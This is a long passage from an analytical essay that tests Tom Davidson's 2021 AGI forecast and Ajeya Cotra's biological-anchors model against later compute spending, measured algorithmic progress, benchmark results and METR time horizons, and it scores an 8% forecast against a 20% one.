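For the second step, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double about every two years, capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. When she released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux".

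Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 was close. If the price per FLOP had fallen from GPT-3's level at the rate she assumed, $1 billion would have bought about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP that year. Grok 4 used about twice that much compute and cost half as much. Davidson's central case, written a few months later at the same foundation, put the first $1 billion run in 2036.

### Crox's check

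In 2023 Davidson published a different model, which estimated the compute needed for AGI much as Cotra had. He added a simulation of how AI would speed up AI research, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data, and Astral Codex Ten also applied the comparison to Cotra's report.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Observed |
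|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Part of the compute shortfall is there because the forecasters didn't account for training runs getting longer.

The error splits more evenly with other figures. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as it has for the largest runs, algorithms account for just under 60% of the error. Crox himself put the 2023 model's growth in effective compute at only 2.5-fold a year, against about 12-fold observed, and by his numbers the algorithmic share is also a little above half. Algorithmic progress is still the larger error in both cases, but the compute error was not negligible.

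Crox made two changes to the 2023 model to get AGI in 2030, although Astral Codex Ten attributes that date to Epoch AI's growth rates. Those growth rates alone moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He then cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With both changes, the central run gave late 2028, and the average over his scenarios was 2030. The second change relies on seeing what AI systems can do, so the combined result doesn't show what better forecasts of the inputs alone would have achieved.

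A rough calculation from Cotra's assumptions separates the two input errors. It estimates when the largest run would reach the anchor with the most weight, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, in effective compute. The realistic compute path, taken from the rerun of Davidson's model, reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and grows more slowly afterwards.

| | Algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years | Algorithms improve threefold a year |
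|---|---|---|
| Cotra's compute path | 2045 | 2033 |
| Realistic compute path | 2041 | 2031 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithms brings the date forward by ten to twelve years, and correcting the one about compute brings it forward by two to four. The calculation leaves out the limits Cotra set on total algorithmic gains. If those limits applied, the right-hand dates would be later.

Compute spending mattered less here only because Cotra had forecast it well. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, ran Cotra's model with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, less than half of what GPT-4 cost at rental prices. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. Although they were more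 optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, their inputs moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they forecast slow growth in spending and a slower fall in prices.

Cotra's forecast that spending would double every two years, or grow about 1.4-fold a year, may also prove too low from here on. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that total spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, although those totals include the cost of serving customers.

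### One study of image classifiers

Both Cotra and Davidson relied on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown trained later image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and counted the FLOP each one needed. GoogleNet needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, and by 2019 EfficientNet needed 44 times less. The compute needed halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

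Cotra chose a slower rate than the study's. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like image classification, while nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. She also thought that training one might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Her adjustment explains about a third of the gap between her 1.3-fold rate and the observed threefold rate. The rest comes from the study's own rate, which was too low for language models even before she adjusted it.

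Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while the hardest tasks still had a lot of room for improvement. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Astral Codex Ten also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who objected that modelling the rate of progress as a single number instead of a range made her forecast too confident.

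Hernandez and Brown gave several reasons for caution about their own results. They found faster gains in Go, the video game Dota and machine translation, and said it was unclear how far the trend would generalise. The 44-fold figure also depended on when they counted AlexNet's training as finished. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have cut the gain to 30-fold. They also thought that new capabilities probably made up more of the progress than reductions in the compute needed for old ones.

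Their paper even estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, about fourteenfold a year, mostly because compute itself had grown 300,000-fold.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates for language models that support the threefold figure. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed a fourfold gain a year, and another group derived a threefold gain from the prices of open models. The last estimate measures something different from the other two, because prices reflect the cost of running a model as well as how it was trained.

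Other estimates are less precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models within the LLaMA families and gets central estimates of fourfold to eightfold, with some intervals running from no gain to tenfold.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether algorithmic progress has a single yearly rate. They often measure progress in effective compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. This measure is simple to use if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important methods save a far larger proportion in large training runs than in small ones.

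Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. They then trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period. Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. After adding estimates from other papers, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, or at most 1.5-fold a year.

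But when they varied the scale, the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network, grew from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they attributed a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early transformers and another 3.7-fold to better rules for balancing model size against training data. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude. However, their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether the rate depends on scale.

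If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the threefold yearly gain happened because training runs grew. Transformers, for example, would have had a smaller advantage if nobody had trained large ones. The table, which attributes three quarters of Cotra's shortfall to algorithms, would then attribute too little to compute, because a forecaster who expected larger runs should also have expected larger gains from the same methods.

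### Why faster algorithms lower Davidson's estimate

Davidson used Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain to set X, the number of compute doublings worth one doubling of total research, at 5. With researchers increasing by 11% a year, total research doubles every 6.6 years. A threefold yearly gain is 1.58 doublings of efficiency a year, so

X = 6.6 × 1.58 ≈ 10.5

Doubling X roughly halves the value of each order of magnitude of compute, so the point of even odds moves from 27.4 to 57.5 orders of magnitude after the start of the count. With 17.7 of these covered by 2020 and 7.3 more by 2036 on the realistic compute path, the chance of AGI is

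7.3/(57.5 + 17.7 + 7.3) ≈ 8.8%

With Davidson's original inputs, this rule gave 8.8%. Correcting the compute forecast raises that to 13.9%, and correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress as well brings it back to 8.8%.

The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of algorithmic progress, always with 11% growth in researchers.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | X | AGI by 2036, 2021 compute forecast | AGI by 2036, realistic compute |
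|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, upper limit at small scale) | 4.0 | 9.9% | 15.5% |
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | 5.2 | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Twofold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end) | 6.6 | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| Threefold | 10.5 | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Sixfold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end) | 17 | 3.7% | 6.1% |

With a sixfold gain and the 2021 compute forecast, the rule gives 3.7%, less than the 4.2% from counting years alone. Under this rule, someone who learned that AI researchers were improving their methods extremely fast would have to conclude that AGI was less likely than if they had known only the field's age.

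This is because X is a ratio. Davidson fixed the value of a doubling of research, using typical scientific fields, and then asked how much compute would be worth the same. If a doubling of research saves more compute, each doubling of compute is worth a smaller share of a doubling of research. That comparison is reasonable, but more productive research should also make a doubling of research worth more, and in his model it doesn't. The researcher version counts only how much research people have done, so it stays at 8% whether algorithms improve by 30% a year or sixfold.

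Correcting X changes his published forecast only slightly, because this comparison started with only 5% of the weight. Setting X to 10.5 lowers the central estimate from 7.4% to 7.2% with the old compute forecast, and from 9.4% to 9.2% with realistic compute. The correction matters more without the biological anchors. If the comparison with research had all of compute's 30% initial weight, correcting the compute forecast would raise the central estimate from 5.8% to 7.1%, and then correcting X would lower it to 6.0%.

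X also depends on whose research we count. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives growth rates for the leading companies. Read as continuous rates, these mean growth of about 2.3-fold a year for researchers and threefold for algorithms. Total research then doubles in less than a year, and X is only about 1.3. The compute rule would give 15% with the 2021 forecast and 23% with realistic compute. But the company figures leave out the academic research that the companies draw on, and Davidson's other calculations use growth in the whole field. An X of 1.3 would therefore combine two incompatible measures of research.

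### Counting better algorithms as progress

Hernandez and Brown pointed out that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. A developer with ten times the compute and methods ten times as efficient can do what would once have taken a hundred times the compute. Davidson's framework averages a version in which research brings AGI closer with versions in which compute does, rather than multiplying the two gains.

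The evolution anchor shows how much this leaves out. Suppose its trials were increases in effective compute, the amount that 2020 algorithms would need to reach the same performance. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would add 7.6 orders of magnitude over sixteen years, slightly more than the 7.3 from training compute on the realistic path. The anchor's probability of AGI by 2036 would rise from 24.5% to 40%, and the central estimate from 9.4% to 12.1%. In the version that initially gives 90% of its weight to the log-uniform spread and 10% to AGI being impossible, the estimate would rise from 29% to 59%.

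Those figures require algorithms to become 43 million times more efficient by 2036, which is a large extrapolation from a decade of language models. Davidson also had a principled reason to leave efficiency out, because it is a result of research and not an input. But he had already relaxed that principle when he used Hernandez and Brown's study to set X.

If he had used the same study to account for algorithmic progress in the evolution anchor, he would have added 3.8 orders of magnitude by 2036. This would have raised the central estimate from 7.4% to 9.2%, with his own $1 billion compute forecast and everything else unchanged. Correcting the compute forecast with hindsight raises it to 9.4%.

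## Test the forecast against the gains in AI capability

The isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment is told how large the training runs are but not what the trained systems can do. AI systems have since improved faster than most forecasters expected, including many who were watching them closely. Anyone who now updates the 8% on that evidence should end up well above it. But the gains can't show that 8% was the wrong estimate for someone assumed not to know about them, and even the arrival of AGI would be fairly weak evidence against it.

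### The evidence Davidson left out

Davidson chose not to base his forecast on AI's achievements and methods, comparisons between AI and people, estimates of how far the field had come, or researchers' opinions about when AGI would arrive. He even excluded the modest argument that AGI couldn't arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off.

In an appendix he explained how readers could add some of this evidence afterwards. AI systems at the time beat people at many narrow tasks, but he thought they were not close to human performance at being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. Progress was fast, but he didn't think it was fast enough to close those gaps within a few years, so he advised readers to lower their probability of AGI for that period. How far to lower it depended on how wide they thought the gap was, how quickly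 and steadily they thought AI was improving, and how much they trusted those judgments.

In 2021, looking at AI systems would have lowered the forecast, as in his own adjustment from 8% to 4.6%. Critics who blame the low figure on the missing capability evidence must also argue that readers in 2021 should have been more impressed by the AI systems they saw.

Davidson also wrote that a prior like his stops being useful once people can measure what fraction of the way they have come towards a goal. They can then extrapolate from the rate of progress, as forecasters have long done for the number of transistors on a chip. AGI had no accepted measure of that kind in 2021 and still has none, but some of today's measures come closer.

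### Gains since 2021

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

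Mathematics has a longer record. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, tracked the best scores on MATH, a set of contest problems, in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers FrontierMath, a much harder math test, and OSWorld, a test of simple computer use.

| Measure | Starting point | Later results |
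|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% in August 2021 | 50.3% in June 2022; 69.6% in June 2023 |
| FrontierMath | 2% in late 2024 | 40.7% for 2025 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% in late 2024 | 72.6% for 2025 |
| METR's time horizon | About 1 hour in March 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes in late 2025; up to 27 hours in November 2026 |

Time horizons are also growing faster than they used to. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

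The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis but allowed for errors in the human times, which METR's original method treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

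Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, when the best models were already past the 30-minute mark.

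A bigger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

By a rough extrapolation, going from today's horizon of 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings. That would happen in the second half of 2028 at the recent pace, or in early 2030 at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025. If we divide today's horizon by 41 to allow for messier work, the slower pace still reaches 2,000 hours in early 2033, before the forecast ends in 2036. The discount may have to grow, though, because Naam finds that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. And a system that finishes half of all year-long software projects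 might still fall short of AGI in other kinds of work.

Even so, the considerations Davidson used to lower his near-term estimate now mostly support raising it. The gap has narrowed a great deal in mathematics and software, and progress has sped up. The remaining doubt is whether these gains carry over to everything else people do.

### How well did people who could see the systems do?

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group set up an AI forecasting contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Professional forecasters recruited through the platform Hypermind predicted the best score AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of the next four years.

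For June 2022, the forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to postgraduate level. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far above the range they considered likely. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

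The forecast for MATH was too low partly because of when the question closed. Google's model Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% that same day. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so the result still came about three years early.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give, which made some forecasts look more confident than they were. He had also paid Samotsvety, a respected group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety had given only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

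The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, was a much larger test, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known answers so far. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI.

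| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually removed. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favored the rule.

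Forecasters learned from the early misses. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both near the middle of his forecast distributions. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40%, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

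Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecasts are harder to score. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) revisits her January forecast, which gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks of that forecast, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. The 27 hours in METR's November update is much closer to her first forecast, but it comes from harder tasks than she had in mind.

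One tournament question comparable to Davidson's asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and domain experts 9%. With its original inputs, Davidson's central model gives about 5% for AGI by the end of 2030. The two questions aren't identical, since the tournament's depends on one person's verdict and a different definition of AGI. Still, Davidson's model used no information about any AI system and gave a higher probability than the superforecasters, who could look at all of them.

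We can't use a poor record of forecasting benchmark results to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. This is the closest check available, though it concerns beliefs about risk rather than the date of AGI.

### How much of the gain came from compute?

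If capabilities had risen for reasons unrelated to training compute, a forecaster who gave compute more weight would have been right by luck. Compute clearly contributed, but it seems to have accounted for a larger share of the gains before 2024 than since.

Steinhardt tried to break down the gains of 2022 and 2023 by cause, and attributes the rise in MMLU scores mainly to scale. GPT-4 set the MMLU record with five worked examples in its prompt and no training aimed at the test.

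The evidence from MATH is more mixed. Minerva, the model that produced the 2022 jump, had trained on 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. A version of GPT-4 set the 2023 record with a gain of 18 percentage points. Steinhardt's earlier reasoning implied that a larger and better-trained model should add about 6 of those points. He suspects that much of the rest came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. A similar method had raised another model's score on a simpler mathematics test from 74% to 82%.

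In the same GPT-4 study, a better way of choosing among many attempted answers added about 10 more points at run time, after training. The contest didn't count that result because of the data it relied on. Davidson's compute trials also miss gains of this kind, including those from models that reason at length before they answer. One such model, OpenAI's o3, raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

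Training compute alone also can't explain the recent acceleration in time horizons, unless some threshold made each extra unit of compute more valuable. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with no sign of a recent speed-up, while the growth of time horizons has gone from 3.6-fold to tenfold a year. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps in capability.

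Reinforcement learning probably accounts for part of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically check answers and reward correct ones. It finds no such change on WeirdML V2, a test that allows no outside tools and has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning, though it has only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

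Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so compute is still part of this explanation. The essay *METR time horizons*, from early 2026, argued that developers were rapidly expanding a small part of their training budgets, and that progress should slow in 2026 or 2027, once that part had become a large share of the total. METR's data showed no slowdown as of November 2026. If the argument is right, progress depended on how developers divided their compute as well as on how much they had.

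AI systems have also begun to speed up research on their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

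Davidson's researcher version measures effort in human researcher-years. If AI systems now do a growing share of the research, this measure understates how much work is going into AGI, and correcting the compute forecast would not fix that. His central estimate also barely reflects better algorithms, another cause of the gains in AI capability.

This evidence doesn't cleanly separate the effects of scale, algorithms, data and reasoning at run time, because they depend on one another. Particular skills also don't follow scale closely. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), the effect of scale on how well models predict text is well studied, but its effect on specific abilities is much less settled. A forecaster in 2021 with perfect knowledge of future training runs would still have had to guess what the models could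 do.

### Has AGI arrived?

AGI has not yet arrived by Davidson's definition. That definition covers virtually all cognitive work, so persistent failures in ordinary tasks are enough to rule it out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

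METR found similar weaknesses in November 2026, although the best models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

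Epoch AI and METR are both research organisations, so these tests cover a small part of the economy. They are still more relevant to the definition than a time horizon. A 50% success rate on a 27-hour task would be poor for a competent professional, and the horizon doesn't include the cost of running the model.

Davidson gave his 8% to a much harder goal than building software that outperforms most people at most checkable problems. Someone who defined AGI as the easier goal could reasonably say that it is already here, but that wouldn't show a mistake in his forecast.

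### What the new evidence does to the forecast

Some people who follow these measures now expect AGI soon. The essay *METR time horizons* gives a median date of early 2029, about three years away, which implies at least even odds of AGI by 2036. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help, less than a year away. He lists several ways this could be wrong, including undiscovered bottlenecks.

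Davidson's model, updated to the end of 2025 and given realistic compute growth, gives a 5.5% probability of AGI between 2026 and 2036. How much the recent gains in AI capability should raise that probability depends on how much more likely those gains are if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

| How many times likelier the gains are if AGI arrives by 2036 | Probability of AGI from 2026 to 2036 |
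|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 5.5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 17 | 50% |

Computers have beaten people at many things, starting with arithmetic and chess, without AGI following soon after, which is a reason to doubt the higher factors. But a factor of one is hard to defend, because today's gains come from general systems that work across many fields and now seem to be speeding up AI research itself. That would be surprising if AGI were still decades away. A factor of four already brings the estimate back to about the 20% that Laplace's rule gave.

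A much higher probability today is compatible with 8% having been a sensible starting point.

### Scoring 8% against 20%

Davidson's forecast contains no benchmark predictions, so the only way to score it is by whether AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

An observer who starts out trusting the two forecasters equally should update modestly whether or not AGI arrives in time. If it does, the observer should favour the 20% forecaster by 71% to 29%, because that forecaster gave the outcome 2.5 times as much probability (20/8). If it doesn't, the observer should favour the 8% forecaster by 53% to 47%, because the ratio is then 1.15 (92/80). Neither result comes close to showing that the losing forecast was miscalibrated.

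The years since 2021 provide even less evidence. Davidson's published model gave a probability of about 3% for AGI by the end of 2026, and Laplace's rule gave 8.5%, so the absence of AGI so far favours the model over the rule by a factor of only 1.06.

We would need many such events to distinguish with any confidence between a forecaster who always says 8% and one who always says 20%. If the true frequency were 20%, it would take about 42 independent questions, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the 8% forecaster. If it were 8%, it would take about 54 to reach the same odds against the 20% forecaster.

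Those questions might come from history, though they can't come from AGI. As future work, Davidson suggested collecting the developments that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, applying his method to each one, and checking how often the predicted events happened.

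## Judge the forecast by what was known in early 2021

Davidson could have made a better spending forecast in March 2021 from evidence he already had. His colleague Cotra expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, eleven years earlier than his central case, and the spending trend he cited implied the same year. But this mistake made little difference to his answer. Using Cotra's spending path in his model raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.4% to 8.5%.

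### The compute trend before 2021

The best-known evidence on training compute was OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the pattern of chips doubling in power every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. Before 2012, training compute had grown at roughly that slower pace, according to *AI and Compute*, a January 2022 report by Lohn and Musser. Growth sped up after AlexNet drew researchers to deep learning, which needs a lot of computation.

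OpenAI called the trend a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told a congressional committee in 2018 that he expected the trend to last five more years with existing hardware technology. If it had, the largest run of 2023 would have used about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 400 times as much as Gemini Ultra. Davidson's central path was too low by a factor of about 70 in 2025, so extending the trend in 2018 would have produced a bigger error in the other direction.

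Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford to keep increasing training compute at the current rate. Compute in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every four to twelve years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from about $10 million, his estimate of the cost of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go.

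At that rate, an experiment would cost $20 billion within about four years, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. Within five or six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US output, about the share that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by only three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, unless AI transformed the economy.

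By the time Davidson wrote, growth in training compute had stalled. By Carey's figures, AlphaGo Zero's training in 2017 took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's training in 2020 took less than twice as much, whereas OpenAI's trend would have predicted about 500 times as much. Spending may even have fallen. Carey calculated that AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $35 million at public cloud prices, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3, although he thought Google's own cost was nearer $3 million.

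A forecaster in early 2021 could therefore read the record as a six-year surge that had either ended or paused. Some recent events suggested a pause. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2020, OpenAI's paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute grows, which gave developers a reason to expect better results from larger training runs. OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as its predecessor. Davidson cited both the paper and GPT-3.

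### Was $1 billion by 2036 too low?

Davidson called his $100 million case conservative because GPT-3's cost was already within a factor of about 30 of it, and spending had recently risen more than tenfold every two years. Extending that growth from GPT-3 gives a $100 million training run in 2023, a $1 billion run in 2025 and a $100 billion run in 2029. Even his aggressive case, which put the $100 billion run in 2036, assumed that spending growth would slow substantially.

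The table compares forecasts for the cost of the largest training run. The 2036 figures for Cotra and the superforecasters are extrapolated from the growth rates each expected.

| Forecast | Largest run in 2025 | Largest run in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending trend of 2012 to 2018, extended from GPT-3 | $1.5 billion | $460 trillion |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion | About $45 billion |
| Davidson's central case, 2021 | About $25 million, if growth is steady | $1 billion |
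| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million (for 2024) | About $100 million |
| Actual cost | About $490 million (Grok 4) | |

Davidson was right that spending could not keep growing at that pace, because by 2036 a single training run would have cost more than four times the world's annual output. But this explains only why spending had to slow eventually. Carey put the limits at $20 billion for a company and $200 billion for a government, and $1 billion was a twentieth of what one large technology company spent on research each year. Justifying a central forecast of $1 billion requires a different argument, that nobody would want to spend more.

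That argument had some merit in early 2021. Carey stressed that his limits were upper bounds and that the trend could end sooner if AI proved less useful than people hoped. It was also too early to tell whether large models would make money, since OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3 only in mid-2020.

Cotra also considered willingness to spend. She estimated how much companies would pay for a whole project to build transformative AI and what share would go to the final training run, then worked backwards to a growth rate. Davidson had read her draft and took several of his figures from it. Her central path reaches about $45 billion in 2036, much closer to his aggressive case than to his central one. In his discussion of the spending cases, he gives no reason for setting his central case so far below hers.

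He could have pointed out that Cotra's path already looked too high. She put the largest run at $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million a year later, well above GPT-3's $4.6 million. However, Hadshar notes that Cotra thought unreleased models probably cost two to eight times as much as published ones. That would put the largest run of 2020 between $9 million and $37 million, a range that includes her forecast. A cautious reader might still have lowered her forecast, but dividing her 2036 figure by ten would have left $4.5 billion, well above Davidson's central case.

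Later forecasts show how unusual Cotra's view was. The superforecasters of 2022 had another year of evidence, but they still expected so little growth that their figure for 2036 about matched Davidson's conservative case. According to Hadshar, many of the tournament's forecasters estimated current costs and added a modest multiplier. In 2022, Cotra also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. So Davidson's central case was not extreme by the standards of skilled forecasters, though most of them had studied the subject far less than Cotra had.

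The trend he cited turned out to be a good guide to the next five years. Spending on the largest training run rose about 107-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, or tenfold every two and a half years. Nobody could have known this in March 2021, and evidence from the three years before GPT-3 suggested otherwise. But it is fair to criticize him for treating an almost complete end to the surge as his central case, when the evidence supported it only as one possibility among several.

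Davidson's assumption about the years after 2036 is harder to defend. In the calculation behind his central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, spending on the largest training run stays at $1 billion for those 64 years, even though the economy would presumably keep growing. He described his forecasts for that period as crude.

### Did compute deserve more weight?

A critic in 2021 could also have argued that the scaling-law paper and GPT-3 had made compute more informative than the number of years passed. Davidson gave compute and years the same initial weight. He cited the scaling-law paper, along with the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, as support for the claim that compute drives progress. He also admitted that including this claim gave his isolated person some extra knowledge. Since he had already used that evidence to include compute, he could also have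 used it when setting the weights.

He answered that the more speculative the reasoning behind a version of the model is, the less weight forecasters should give it. The speculative part is how much compute AGI needs. Scaling laws relate compute to errors in predicting text, but nobody in 2021 knew how low those errors would have to go before a model could do every cognitive task.

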